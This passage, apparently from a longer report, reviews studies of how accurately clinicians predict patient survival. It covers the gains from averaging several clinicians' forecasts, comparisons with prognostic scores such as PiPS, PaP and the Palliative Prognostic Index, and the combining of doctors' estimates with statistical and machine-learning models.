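The doctors gave percentages only in the third month. These matched the outcomes fairly well, with about half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival still alive after six months. All 27 forecasts of certain death and all 53 forecasts of certain survival were correct. Nobody had asked the doctors for percentages before the training, so it is impossible to tell whether the training improved their calibration or they were already well calibrated.

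## Are several clinicians better than one?

Training has done little so far to make individual clinicians better forecasters. Hospitals could instead combine the forecasts of several clinicians, most simply by averaging their percentages.

### Why averaging helps

Dr Hall gives a patient a 20% risk of death and Dr Iqbal gives the same patient 60%, so their average forecast is 40%. The table shows the Brier scores.

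| | Hall (20%) | Iqbal (60%) | Mean of the two scores | Average forecast (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient dies | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Patient lives | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Either way, the average forecast scores 0.04 better than the two doctors do on average. To see why, let m be the average forecast, d half the gap between the two forecasts, and y the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The doctors' forecasts are then m − d and m + d, and the mean of their scores is

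[(m − d − y)² + (m + d − y)²] / 2 = (m − y)² + d²

The term (m − y)² is the score of the average forecast. Since d² is never negative, this score is never worse than the mean of the doctors' scores, and it is better whenever they disagree. Here d is 0.2, so the gain is 0.04. With more than two doctors, the gain is the variance of their forecasts.

The average forecast can still score worse than the better of the two doctors. If the patient dies, Iqbal's score of 0.16 is better than the average forecast's 0.36. Averaging is safer than picking a doctor at random, but if a hospital knew that Iqbal was a much better forecaster, it might do best to rely on her alone. Over many patients, the average forecast beats the better doctor only if the mean of d² is more than half the difference between the two doctors' Brier scores.

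In PiPS2, the British palliative care study, doctors' forecasts of survival to 30 days had a Brier score of 0.169 and nurses' had a score of 0.192 (lower is better). Averaging each doctor's forecast with the nurse's would have improved on the doctors' score only if the two forecasts typically differed by more than about 21 percentage points.

### Two junior doctors against one senior

In *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?* (1990), Poses and colleagues tested averaging physicians' estimates in intensive care. For each of 269 consecutive admissions, an intern or resident, a fellow and an attending physician independently estimated, within 24 hours, the patient's chance of surviving to leave hospital.

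| | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Intern or resident | 0.83 | 0.126 |
| Fellow | 0.85 | 0.127 |
| Attending physician | 0.86 | 0.119 |
| Average of resident and fellow | 0.85 | 0.117 |

The attending physicians were better calibrated than either group of junior doctors. Averaging the two junior forecasts gave slightly better calibration than the attending physicians' own forecasts, but barely changed how well the forecasts ranked patients by risk. Poses and colleagues suggest that averaging offsets people's tendency to give extreme estimates.

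The average forecast beat the attending physicians' score by only 0.002 but beat the junior doctors' mean score by nearly 0.01. By the formula above, a gain of nearly 0.01 means that the resident and the fellow typically differed by about 20 percentage points on the same patient.

### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters make. Suppose every doctor on a ward understates the risk of death by 10 percentage points on average, and each doctor's forecasts vary around that level with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the other doctors' forecasts. A single doctor's expected Brier score is then 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 worse than if the doctor had stated the true risk. For the average of n doctors' forecasts, the excess is 0.01 + 0.04/n, which is 0.03 with two doctors and 0.02 with four. The excess stays above 0.01 however many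 doctors are added.

Clinicians do share these errors. In the Edmonton cancer centre studied by Shahzad and colleagues, all 11 professional groups overestimated survival. Their median estimates exceeded median survival by 17% (nurse practitioners) to 140% (pharmacists), so averaging across professions would still have overestimated survival. Shared errors can also be pessimistic. Boeck and colleagues found that doctors and nurses in intensive care overstated the risk of death by about the same amount. The remedy in both cases is to correct the forecasts against past outcomes, as with Dr Adams.

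Averaging can also make well-calibrated forecasts too cautious when clinicians know different things, although it helps when their forecasts are too extreme. Suppose half the patients on a ward die, and two doctors each notice a different warning sign in the same patient. Each sign multiplies the odds of death by 4, independently of the other. Each doctor correctly forecasts an 80% chance of death from one sign, so their average is also 80%. But a doctor who knew about both signs would multiply the odds by 16 and forecast 94%.

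Pooling may have made an estimate too low in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* (2024). The researchers combined experts' estimates of 30-day mortality for a set of written cases, giving more weight to experts who had performed better. The patient with the highest pooled risk was a man in his eighties who lived in an institution and had metastatic cancer, severe heart failure and end-stage kidney failure. His estimated risk was 50.8%, which the researchers considered rather low. The individual experts may also have underestimated the risk, and with written cases there are no actual deaths to check the estimate against.

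### Counting votes

*The simple observational critical care studies* combined yes-or-no predictions of hospital survival from a student, a nurse and a physician, made within three hours of each patient's admission to a Dutch intensive care unit. Of the 827 patients, 22% died in hospital.

| | Patients | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 827 | 0.61 (0.57–0.64) |
| Nurses | 709 | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) |
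| Physicians | 507 | 0.68 (0.63–0.73) |
| Number of votes for death | 481 | 0.70 (0.65–0.76) |

Each additional vote for death multiplied the odds of death by 2.4, so a patient with three votes had about 14 times the odds of a patient with none. The paper concludes that combining the estimates made them more accurate. But the number of votes predicted death only slightly better than the physicians' estimates alone, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the two figures cover different sets of patients.

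As with the confidence ratings in Philadelphia, part of the gain may come from having fewer tied pairs, because a count from zero to three sorts patients into four groups instead of two. A single Dutch physician might have done as well as the three votes by giving a percentage.

Voting also discards information, since three clinicians would all vote for survival whether they put the risk of death at 40% or at 1%. Averaging their percentages would preserve the difference.

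### When doctor and nurse agree

In *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014) studied forecasts at a Danish hospital. The first member of the nursing staff and the first physician to see each patient estimated, as a percentage, the patient's risk of dying in hospital. Of 2,848 admissions, 89 (3.1%) ended in death. The AUROC was 0.82 for nursing staff and 0.76 for physicians, and both groups were poorly calibrated.

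Both gave a figure for 507 admissions. In the 385 where the two figures were within five percentage points of each other, the AUROC was 0.898 and calibration appeared almost perfect. In the other 122, the AUROC was 0.732.

Brabrand and colleagues sorted existing forecasts into two groups by whether the clinicians agreed. Agreement didn't change anyone's forecast, so the comparison doesn't show that conferring improves forecasts. The patients in the two groups were probably very different. A nurse and a physician who both think a patient is safe might say 1% and 3%, which counts as agreement. For a sicker patient they might say 20% and 40%, which counts as disagreement even though both are worried. The agreement group would then contain mostly patients who were clearly safe, perhaps with a few who were clearly dying, and the disagreement group would contain most of the difficult cases.

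The figures are also imprecise. Physicians assessed only 21 of the patients who died, so the two groups together contain at most 21 deaths. Their confidence intervals overlap (0.77 to 1.00 and 0.60 to 0.87). The evidence for near-perfect calibration is a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is unreliable with so few deaths. When a nurse and a physician who both had under five years' experience agreed, the AUROC was 0.82, no higher than for nursing staff in general.

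Agreement between clinicians may still identify forecasts that deserve more trust, as it did for some of the outcomes predicted in Philadelphia, but averaging can hardly improve those forecasts. If two forecasts are within five points of each other, d is at most 0.025 and the Brier score improves by at most 0.0006. A 40-point disagreement brings an improvement of 0.04, over sixty times as much, so a second opinion adds most for patients whose prognosis is least clear.

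### Averaging or discussion?

Discussion lets clinicians share facts, which averaging does not. The two doctors who had each noticed a different warning sign could reach 94% by talking. But discussion can spread one person's mistake. If a senior doctor speaks first and everyone else adjusts towards the senior doctor's estimate, the team has little more than one opinion.

In *Prognosticating in patients with advanced cancer* (2013), Gwilliam, Keeley and colleagues studied discussion between doctors and nurses at 18 English palliative care services. A doctor and a nurse separately predicted whether each patient would live for "days", "weeks" or "months or more". If they differed, the researchers asked them to discuss the patient and agree on a prediction.

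| | Right | Too long | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (829 forecasts) | 56.3% | 31.0% | 12.7% |
| Nurses (954) | 55.2% | 33.8% | 11.0% |
| Agreed forecasts (987) | 57.5% | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| Patients (290) | 52.1% | 45.2% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the agreed forecasts were better than those of doctors or nurses alone. The results support this only for nurses, since the difference from doctors could easily be due to chance. Agreed forecasts were too long just as often as doctors' own forecasts were. When the agreed forecast was "days", it was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for doctors alone.

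If no discussion took place, the researchers used the doctor's forecast as the agreed one, or the nurse's if there was no doctor's. The published counts imply that about 190 of the 987 agreed forecasts came from only one person, which would make any benefit from discussion look smaller.

Adding patients' own forecasts would probably have made the optimism worse. Of the 47 patients who gave a forecast and died within two weeks, only two had expected to live for "days".

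PiPS2 used the same procedure, and 61.9% of its agreed forecasts were right. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* used narrower bands. When these are grouped into days, weeks and months, about 61% of doctors' individual forecasts and 60% of nurses' were right, though the match is approximate because the boundaries differ slightly. The doctors' forecasts were too long for about 26% of patients, and the agreed forecasts were too long for 27%. Discussion therefore seems to have made little difference to accuracy or optimism.

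Earlier research is mixed. Gwilliam and colleagues cite two studies in which involving a team did not significantly improve forecasts. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*, the main report of that project, describes agreed forecasts as more accurate than individual staff members' forecasts, but adds that a second opinion takes time and is not always available.

Clinicians who hear a second opinion also tend to give it less weight than their own. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care staff to read summaries of five patients and estimate each patient's chance of surviving two weeks. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told half of them that the second estimate came from a clinician in another profession and the other half that it came from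 an algorithm, but everyone saw the algorithm's estimates.

On average, participants moved 31% of the way towards a supposed colleague's estimate and 44% of the way towards the algorithm's. Averaging their own estimate with the other one would mean moving 50%. Doctors moved 27% of the way towards a supposed nurse's estimate, and nurses moved 32% towards a supposed doctor's. If Dr Hall forecast 20% and then moved 31% of the way towards Dr Iqbal's 60%, the new forecast would be about 32%.

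If two clinicians make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts halves the expected squared error. Moving 31% of the way toward the other clinician's forecast every time does almost as well, cutting the error by 43%. But participants varied greatly in how far they moved (the standard deviation was 33 percentage points), which shrinks the cut to about 21% unless clinicians can tell when the other person is more likely to be right. Bruun and colleagues did not test whether the revised forecasts were more accurate.

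None of these studies compared averaging with discussion for the same patients. The best evidence for averaging is a clear gain in calibration among junior doctors, while discussion has improved accuracy by a percentage point or two. A team could use both by having everyone write down a percentage before anyone speaks. They could then share what they know about the patient, revise their figures privately and average them. Poses and colleagues compare averaging to a vote by secret ballot, which prevents junior staff from following the senior doctor.

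### How many opinions are worth having?

The 1990 intensive care results allow a rough projection, if we assume that additional doctors would forecast as well as the residents and fellows did and disagree with one another as much.

| Doctors averaged | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.109 |
| Unlimited | 0.108 |

The second forecast provides half of the total gain possible from averaging. The third forecast adds another sixth of that total, and the fourth another twelfth. Two or three independent forecasts are therefore enough for most purposes, especially if each takes a clinician's time.

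*Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* tested averages of two, three and four doctors' forecasts. On average, calibration and discrimination improved with each doctor added. But the best result came from averaging only the two types of doctor that had performed best individually. Adding weaker forecasters to a strong pair can therefore make the average worse. The researchers identified the best pair only after seeing the outcomes, so its advantage may be partly luck. A hospital would need records of its doctors' past forecasts to choose such a pair in advance.

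It also helps to ask people who are likely to make different mistakes. In Geneva, Escher and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.48 between intensive care doctors' and internists' forecasts of survival with intensive care. Averaging forecasts that differ this much could reduce error substantially, although the correlation doesn't show how many errors the two doctors shared.

Recent work on pooled medical judgment mostly concerns diagnosis. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of family doctors by combining diagnoses the doctors had made independently. They also looked at what happened when the doctors had a computerised decision aid.

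A group forecast could also include an AI model's estimate. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* did not quite test this, because its participants saw a model's estimate and then revised their own prognosis, so the final forecast was still one clinician's. Comparisons between people and models often involve single forecasters too. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* notes that the psychologist Paul Meehl's case for statistical models often relied on individual people's predictions, so a model that beats a typical doctor might not beat the average of three doctors' forecasts.

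## Do prognostic scores and alerts improve on clinicians?

A prognostic score is a formula that turns facts about a patient, such as pulse, weight loss and blood results, into a risk of death or a survival category. Anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer, whereas two doctors often disagree about the same patient. A score could be useful because it forecasts better than clinicians do, because it adds information to their forecasts even if it is no better than they are, or because seeing it changes what they expect or do.

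### Palliative scores against palliative care staff

The main purpose of PiPS2 was to test the PiPS models, which researchers had built to forecast survival in advanced cancer without relying on clinicians' intuition. PiPS-A uses facts staff can gather at the bedside, and PiPS-B adds blood results. Each has one formula for the chance of surviving 14 days and another for 56 days. A set of rules then converts the two chances into a forecast of "days", "weeks" or "months". All the formulas still depend partly on intuition, because they include a clinician's rating of the patient's general health on a seven-point scale.

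*The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* compares these categories with forecasts that a doctor and a nurse agreed on. PiPS-B was right for 910 of 1,484 patients and the clinicians for 914. Both were more accurate than predicting "months" for every patient, which would have been right for about 49%. PiPS-A was clearly less accurate than the clinicians.

Earlier results were more favorable to the models. In the study that developed them, PiPS-B was more accurate than doctors or nurses working alone, but not clearly more accurate than their agreed forecasts. *A systematically structured review of biomarkers of dying in cancer patients* reports that in a South Korean palliative care ward, PiPS-A was right for 52.0% of 202 patients, PiPS-B for 49.5% and clinicians for 46.5%. The largest gap is about 11 patients, so these differences could be due to chance.

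The clinicians in PiPS2 were also hard to improve on. Most worked in palliative care. The doctors had a median of nine years' professional experience, and the nurses had a median of 19. The researchers suggest that PiPS-B might help more where staff have less experience with dying patients, but PiPS2 did not test this.

In *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021) tested four other tools on the same patients. One was the Palliative Prognostic Index (PPI), which combines the patient's physical functioning with how much they eat and whether they have delirium, swelling or breathlessness at rest. It predicts whether the patient will survive for less than three weeks, three to six weeks, or longer. The clinicians' forecasts in this comparison came from the doctor, or from the nurse if the doctor had given none.

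| | PiPS-B | PiPS-A | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,484 | 1,802 | 1,828 |
| Tool right | 61.3% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Clinicians right | 61.6% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| Only the tool right | 15.2% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Only the clinicians right | 15.4% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| Neither right | 23.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

PiPS-A did badly in this table even though its probabilities were good. For survival to 14 days, its AUROC was 0.825 and its calibration slope was 0.98, close to the ideal of 1. The rules that turn probabilities into categories may be part of the problem, and the researchers suggest adjusting them. PiPS-B ranked patients slightly better over 14 days (AUROC 0.837) but somewhat overestimated survival, mainly for patients whose predicted chance of survival was 57–74%.

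### Scores can be miscalibrated too

The Feliu Prognostic Nomogram uses a patient's physical functioning, three blood test results and the time between diagnosis and terminal illness to calculate the chance of surviving 15, 30 and 60 days. Stone and colleagues compared its median forecast for 1,432 patients with the clinicians'.

| Survival to | Nomogram | Clinicians | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
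| 15 days | 72.0% | 80% | 80.7% |
| 30 days | 50.3% | 70% | 65.1% |
| 60 days | 28.9% | 50% | 47.1% |

The nomogram's forecasts were too pessimistic at all three dates, although Stone and colleagues call it well calibrated because its calibration slope was 1.05. A slope near 1 means only that the risks have about the right spread. The median forecast can differ from the survival rate even if every forecast is correct, but that can hardly explain a gap of 18 percentage points at 60 days, given that three quarters of the patients had a forecast of 45% or less.

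The Palliative Performance Scale, which the expert doctors in the British training research relied on most, shows why such errors arise. It measures physical functioning and does not itself predict survival, but researchers can look up how long patients at each level have lived. Stone and colleagues compared their results with those of a Canadian hospice service with 6,066 patients.

| Score on the scale | Median survival, Canada | Median survival, PiPS2 |
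|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day | 2 days |
| 20% | 2 days | 6 days |
| 30% | 5 days | 20 days |
| 40% | 13 days | 24 days |
| 50% | 28 days | 40 days |
| 60% | 43 days | 65 days |
| 70% | 63 days | 99 days |

The scale ranked patients in the same order in both places. But a British doctor using the Canadian figures would have expected a patient who scored 30% to live for five days, while half of the British patients with that score lived for 20 days or more. So a score can rank patients well and still need correction, as Dr Adams's forecasts did, before another hospital uses its figures.

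### A score with the clinician inside it

The Palliative Prognostic Score (PaP) includes the clinician's own forecast of survival as one of its six components, so it can't be compared with clinicians as an independent method. The other components are physical functioning, loss of appetite, breathlessness, the white blood cell count and the percentage of those cells that are lymphocytes. The points for each component add up to a total between 0 and 17.5, with higher totals meaning a worse outlook. The total places the patient in one of three groups, in which the chance of surviving 30 days is more than 70%, 30–70% or less than 30%. The clinician's forecast is weighted heavily, so the score is awkward to use when the clinician has little idea how long the patient will live.

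Stone and colleagues sorted 1,592 patients into these three groups twice, once by PaP score and once by the clinician's estimate of each patient's chance of survival.

| Chance of surviving 30 days | PaP: patients | PaP: survived | Clinicians: patients | Clinicians: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 794 | 86.5% | 790 | 85.3% |
| 30–70% | 655 | 46.7% | 593 | 49.2% |
| Under 30% | 143 | 15.4% | 209 | 23.4% |

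(The paper's discussion gives 17.7% for the last figure, but only 23.4% makes the number of survivors the same under both methods.)

The AUROC is 0.77 for the Palliative Prognostic (PaP) score and 0.76 when calculated from the clinicians' counts. PaP already includes a clinician's forecast, so its other five components seem to have added almost nothing to how well it ranks patients by risk. PaP's worst-prognosis group contained fewer survivors than the clinicians' did, but it also contained fewer of the patients who died (121 of 577, against 160).

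In another hospital, the clinician's forecast made PaP worse. Hui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Clinician prediction of survival versus the Palliative Prognostic Score*, studied 216 patients with advanced cancer at an American cancer centre. For survival to 30 days, the AUROC was 0.57 for the clinician's forecast alone, 0.73 for the full PaP and 0.78 for PaP without that forecast.

PaP gives every clinician's forecast the same weight, however well that clinician can distinguish patients who will die sooner from those who will live longer. These doctors had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than chance, so their forecasts mostly added noise to the total score. A hospital that set the weight from its own doctors' past results would have given these forecasts much less weight.

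### Why some studies favour the scores

Farinholt, Park and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of the Accuracy of Clinician Prediction of Survival*, also found that a score clearly beat doctors at predicting survival to 30 days, with an AUROC of 0.76 for the PPI and 0.58 for the doctors. The two were about equal at 100 days. This finding does not independently support the result on PaP, because both papers analyse the same patients.

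Farinholt and colleagues treated the PPI as a scale and measured only how well it ranked patients. Stone and colleagues applied its published cut-offs and checked whether each patient died when the index predicted. The PPI could rank patients well but predict when they would die badly if its cut-offs did not suit British patients. Of those predicted to die within three weeks, a quarter lived for more than seven weeks.

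The result also depends on which patients are studied. Those in the American study lived a median of 109 days. *Predicting survival in patients with advanced cancer* (Hui, Ross and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison in an acute palliative care unit, where 204 patients lived a median of 10 days. Clinicians there ranked patients as accurately as PaP, the PPI and the Palliative Performance Scale did. For survival to seven days, the clinicians' AUROC was seven or eight percentage points higher than that of PaP or the PPI.

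Clinicians may be better at recognising that a patient is dying now than at identifying the few who will die within a month when most will live longer. But distance from death cannot be the whole explanation. *Clinicians’ Prediction of Survival Is Most Useful for Palliative Care Referral* reports that, among 200 South Korean outpatients, most of them still fairly active, the AUROC for three-month survival was 0.80 for clinicians and 0.71 for a scale of physical functioning.

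### Hip fractures and intensive care

Outside cancer care, doctors did no worse than scores, at least at ranking patients by risk of death. In the hip fracture study, Karres and colleagues compared emergency department doctors with two scores for 244 patients, 18 of whom died within 30 days. The doctors were mostly junior residents and averaged only a year and a half of experience. One score, the Nottingham Hip Fracture Score, is an established British tool that its developers recalibrated in 2012. Karres and colleagues developed the other, the Hip fracture Estimator of Mortality Amsterdam (HEMA).

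| | Doctors | Nottingham score | HEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average forecast of death | 18.0% | 7.4% | 18.9% |
| Deaths | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Share of deaths given a risk above 15% | 78% | 33% | 67% |
| Share of survivors given a risk above 15% | 37% | 14% | 27% |

The differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance, but the differences in calibration are large. The doctors and HEMA both predicted about two and a half times as many deaths as occurred. The Nottingham score's average predicted risk exactly matched the observed death rate, although its predictions were too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk patients.

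In the study by Karres and colleagues, doctors identified more of the patients who died than the Nottingham score or HEMA did, mainly because they rated more patients as high-risk. A doctor's forecast above 15% had a likelihood ratio of 2.1, slightly less than the 2.4 for the Nottingham score and 2.5 for HEMA. Karres and colleagues conclude that doctors were better at identifying high-risk patients, since they gave 78% of those who died a risk above 15%, but a doctor who overstates everybody's risk will put more patients above any fixed threshold, including patients who live.

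Only 15% of studies of clinical decision aids also assessed doctors' judgment, according to a review by Schriger and colleagues that Karres and colleagues cite. The aid outperformed the doctors in two of the 21 studies that compared them.

Evidence from intensive care suggests that doctors rank patients by risk of death more accurately than scoring systems do. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues) reviewed 12 studies published up to 2005 that compared the two. In the seven studies that could be pooled, the AUROC for predictions made in the first 24 hours was 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for the scores.

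That gap probably exaggerates the doctors' advantage. Sinuff and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio, the odds of death among patients predicted to die divided by the odds among those predicted to live. The doctors' odds ratio was more than five times that of the scores in the seven studies (12.4 against 2.3), but only about twice as high across all 12 studies (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). The scores' 0.63 is also low compared with the 0.83 that McClish and Powell found for a model in a single unit.

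Self-fulfilling predictions may also make doctors look more accurate than they are, as they did with Dr Evans, but they can't inflate the accuracy of a score that nobody acted on. The pooled figures measure only how well predictions rank patients by risk, not how well calibrated they are.

### Putting doctor and model together

A score that is only as accurate as clinicians could still be useful if it is wrong about different patients. In PiPS2, PiPS-B and the clinicians were each right for 61% of patients, and at least one of them was right for 77%. A team could reach 77% only if it always knew which of the two to believe when they disagreed. When only one was right, it was the clinicians almost exactly half the time, so always following the same one would have been no more accurate than using either alone.

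The share of patients for whom only PiPS-B was right (15%) also overstates its predictive ability. Forecasting "months" for every patient in PiPS2 would have been right for at least 160 of the 1,833 patients (9%) whom the clinicians got wrong, because those 160 lived for months after the clinicians agreed on a forecast of "weeks".

Percentages give a better test, because researchers can use past patients to fit a formula that gives each forecast the right weight. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death. Dr Jensen gives 80% to half of them and 50% to the other half. Twenty patients in the first half die and ten in the second. Her percentages are far too high, but the patients she rated at higher risk died twice as often as the others. A formula fitted to her past forecasts and their outcomes could replace the model's 30% with 40% for the first half and 20% for the second, lowering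 the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20.

The best-known attempt came from SUPPORT, an American study of hospital patients with one of nine serious illnesses. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) used data from 4,301 patients at five hospitals to build a model of survival over 180 days. The model used diagnosis, age, days already spent in hospital, presence of cancer, neurological function and 11 physiological measurements. They tested it on another 4,028 patients, whose doctors gave their own estimates on the third day of the study.

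The model had an AUROC of 0.78 in the new patients. The doctors ranked patients equally well, but the model was slightly better calibrated. Combining their predictions raised the AUROC to 0.82 and identified more patients with very high or very low chances of survival. If each patient who died were paired with one who survived, the combined prediction would wrongly rank the survivor as more likely to die in about 18 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 22 for the model or the doctors alone.

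Correcting a doctor's percentages with arithmetic would leave the patients in the same order, so it cannot explain the improvement in ranking. The doctors and the model must each have had some information that the other lacked, or used the same information differently.

*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* had a similar result in intensive care. Combining doctors' and models' forecasts gave AUROCs of 0.80–0.83 and Brier scores of 0.13–0.16, both better than doctors or models achieved alone.

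Adding a doctor's opinion also improves models in other groups of patients. *Prediction of Survival for Older Hospitalized Patients* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.74 whose estimates improved when it included the doctor's prognosis. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* reports that adding physicians' and nurses' predictions made a clinical model more accurate for the 303 intensive care patients in Philadelphia.

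PaP also combines clinicians' forecasts with other predictors, and its mixed results show that how it combines them matters. Stone and colleagues cite an Italian study in which PaP had an AUROC of 0.82 and beat both forecasting physicians, whose AUROCs Chu and colleagues give as 0.77 and 0.76. Those physicians could rank patients reasonably well, unlike the doctors at the American cancer centre, whose forecasts worsened the score's performance.

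### Where doctors lose points

A combined forecast can help most if one knows what is wrong with the doctors' own. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) introduced medical researchers to a way of splitting the Brier score that differs from Murphy's. It needs three quantities:

- bias, the average forecast risk of death minus the share of patients who died
- slope, the average forecast for patients who died minus the average for those who survived
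- scatter, how much the forecasts vary among patients with the same outcome (their variance within the two groups, averaged over all patients)

If p is the share who died, then

Brier score = p(1 − p)(1 − slope)² + bias² + scatter

This slope is not the calibration slope. It is 1 only for somebody who gives 100% to everyone who dies and 0% to everyone else. For the three doctors with ten patients each, the sum works out as follows:

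| | Dr Adams | Dr Brook | Dr Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| p(1 − p)(1 − slope)² | 0.154 | 0.24 | 0.167 |
| Bias² | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| Scatter | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Brier score | 0.256 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The paper applied this to forecasts by doctors, their patients, and the relatives or others who would make decisions for the patients. The doctors had the best overall scores, but their forecasts were too pessimistic, which increased their bias, and did not always have less scatter than the other groups' forecasts.

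The comparison of scatter is less damaging than it sounds, because most patients chose the most optimistic answer available, and answers that are nearly all the same have little scatter. Dr Brook's forecasts have no scatter, but they don't distinguish between patients. Dr Clarke's have some even though she is perfectly calibrated, because she gave a 20% risk of death to one patient who died and a 60% risk to two who lived.

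A hospital can correct bias in a doctor's forecasts with a record of past forecasts. Combining the doctor's forecast with a model's, like averaging two doctors' forecasts, will reduce the scatter that comes from one doctor's mood or unusual reading of the signs.

Some groups of doctors have no bias to correct. After Lamont and Christakis described doctors as systematically optimistic, Zhong and Lynn re-examined the SUPPORT data in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*. The data covered 1,757 patients with advanced cancer, for whom 484 doctors had estimated the chances of surviving two and six months. At both times, the average estimates from the doctors and the prognostic model were almost identical to actual survival. When a doctor's estimate differed from the model's, it was about as likely to be higher as lower.

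The second finding compares doctors with a model, which could also be wrong about an individual patient. Matching averages are weak evidence that individual forecasts are accurate, as the nurses' forecasts in PiPS2 showed. The results do rule out a large optimistic bias in this group. Zhong and Lynn suggest that doctors may be more accurate when asked for a patient's chance of surviving to a given date than when asked how long the patient will live, and PiPS2 found this two decades later.

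They are also consistent with SUPPORT doctors' pessimism about patients with obstructive lung disease. A correction based on one disease could therefore worsen forecasts for another.

### Giving doctors the forecast

SUPPORT then tested whether such information would change care. Its trial (Connors 1995, *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*) had 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group (*Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*). Doctors in the intervention group received prognostic estimates for their patients, including the risk of severe disability after two months, and a record of what the patient and family wanted. A specially assigned nurse helped with conversations and arranged meetings.

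None of the five main outcomes improved. GeriPal, a website on geriatrics and palliative care, lists them:

- how early doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders
- whether doctors knew their patients' wishes about resuscitation
- days in intensive care before death
- moderate or severe pain
- use of hospital resources

For the last of these, the ratio between the two groups was 1.05 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12), so the trial rules out a saving of more than about 1%.

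One possible reason is that the forecasts mostly matched what doctors already believed. Doctors' own estimates ranked patients as well as the model's did, and for cancer patients the averages agreed. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* discusses other explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention presented its information badly, and that it was a mistake to try to improve care through individual decisions. Zhong and Lynn favour something like the last of these. They point out that where SUPPORT patients died depended strongly on how many hospital beds the area had, which no forecast would change.

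The trial is poor evidence about forecasting because its outcomes were orders, knowledge of patients' wishes, pain and resources. Doctors' calibration could have improved or stayed the same whether or not these outcomes changed.

### Prompts to have the conversation

More recent trials have paired forecasts with prompts to act on them. At the University of Pennsylvania, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested prompts to cancer clinicians based on machine-learning mortality forecasts, which use a formula that a computer derives from past patients' records. The prompts were meant to increase the number of serious illness conversations, in which clinicians ask patients about their values, goals and wishes for care. In this stepped-wedge trial, groups of clinicians began receiving the prompts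 at different times, in random order. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to care at the end of life in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*.

Most patients with cancer die with no record of a serious illness conversation. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* is the protocol for a later trial in a large academic health system. According to the protocol, prompts that identify high-risk patients are a promising way to get clinicians to record more of these conversations.

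More conversations would not show that clinicians had become better calibrated. An oncologist may have known for months that a patient was likely to die soon but put off the discussion because it was painful or the clinic was running late. A reminder could end the delay without changing the oncologist's forecast. The same explanation could apply to a drop in chemotherapy given close to death. Because the intervention combined a machine's forecast with a reminder, the reminder alone could explain even a large effect. A study would need to compare the same reminder with and without the forecast, or ask clinicians to estimate the percentage chance of death before and after the intervention.

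The later trial plans to include 166 clinicians and about 5,500 patients whom an algorithm has identified as at high risk of dying within six months. The clinicians, the patients, both or neither will receive nudges, some of which will compare clinicians with their peers. The trial can show which nudge works best, but it can't show what the forecast contributes either, because the algorithm selects the patients in every group.

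In a small American pilot study, *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, researchers told hospital doctors on the second day of a patient's stay that a model had identified the patient as at risk of dying, and asked whether they agreed. The doctors agreed about all 42 patients. They may have already recognised the danger and learned nothing from the alert, or they may have agreed because they had just seen the model's answer. Asking for their estimates before the alert would have distinguished the two explanations.

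Clinicians seem willing to change their forecasts. The palliative care staff studied by Bruun and colleagues moved their forecasts 44% of the way towards an estimate they knew came from an algorithm. Whether this improves a forecast depends on the algorithm. A doctor with well-calibrated forecasts who moved halfway towards HEMA's estimates would start to overstate the risk of death after a hip fracture.

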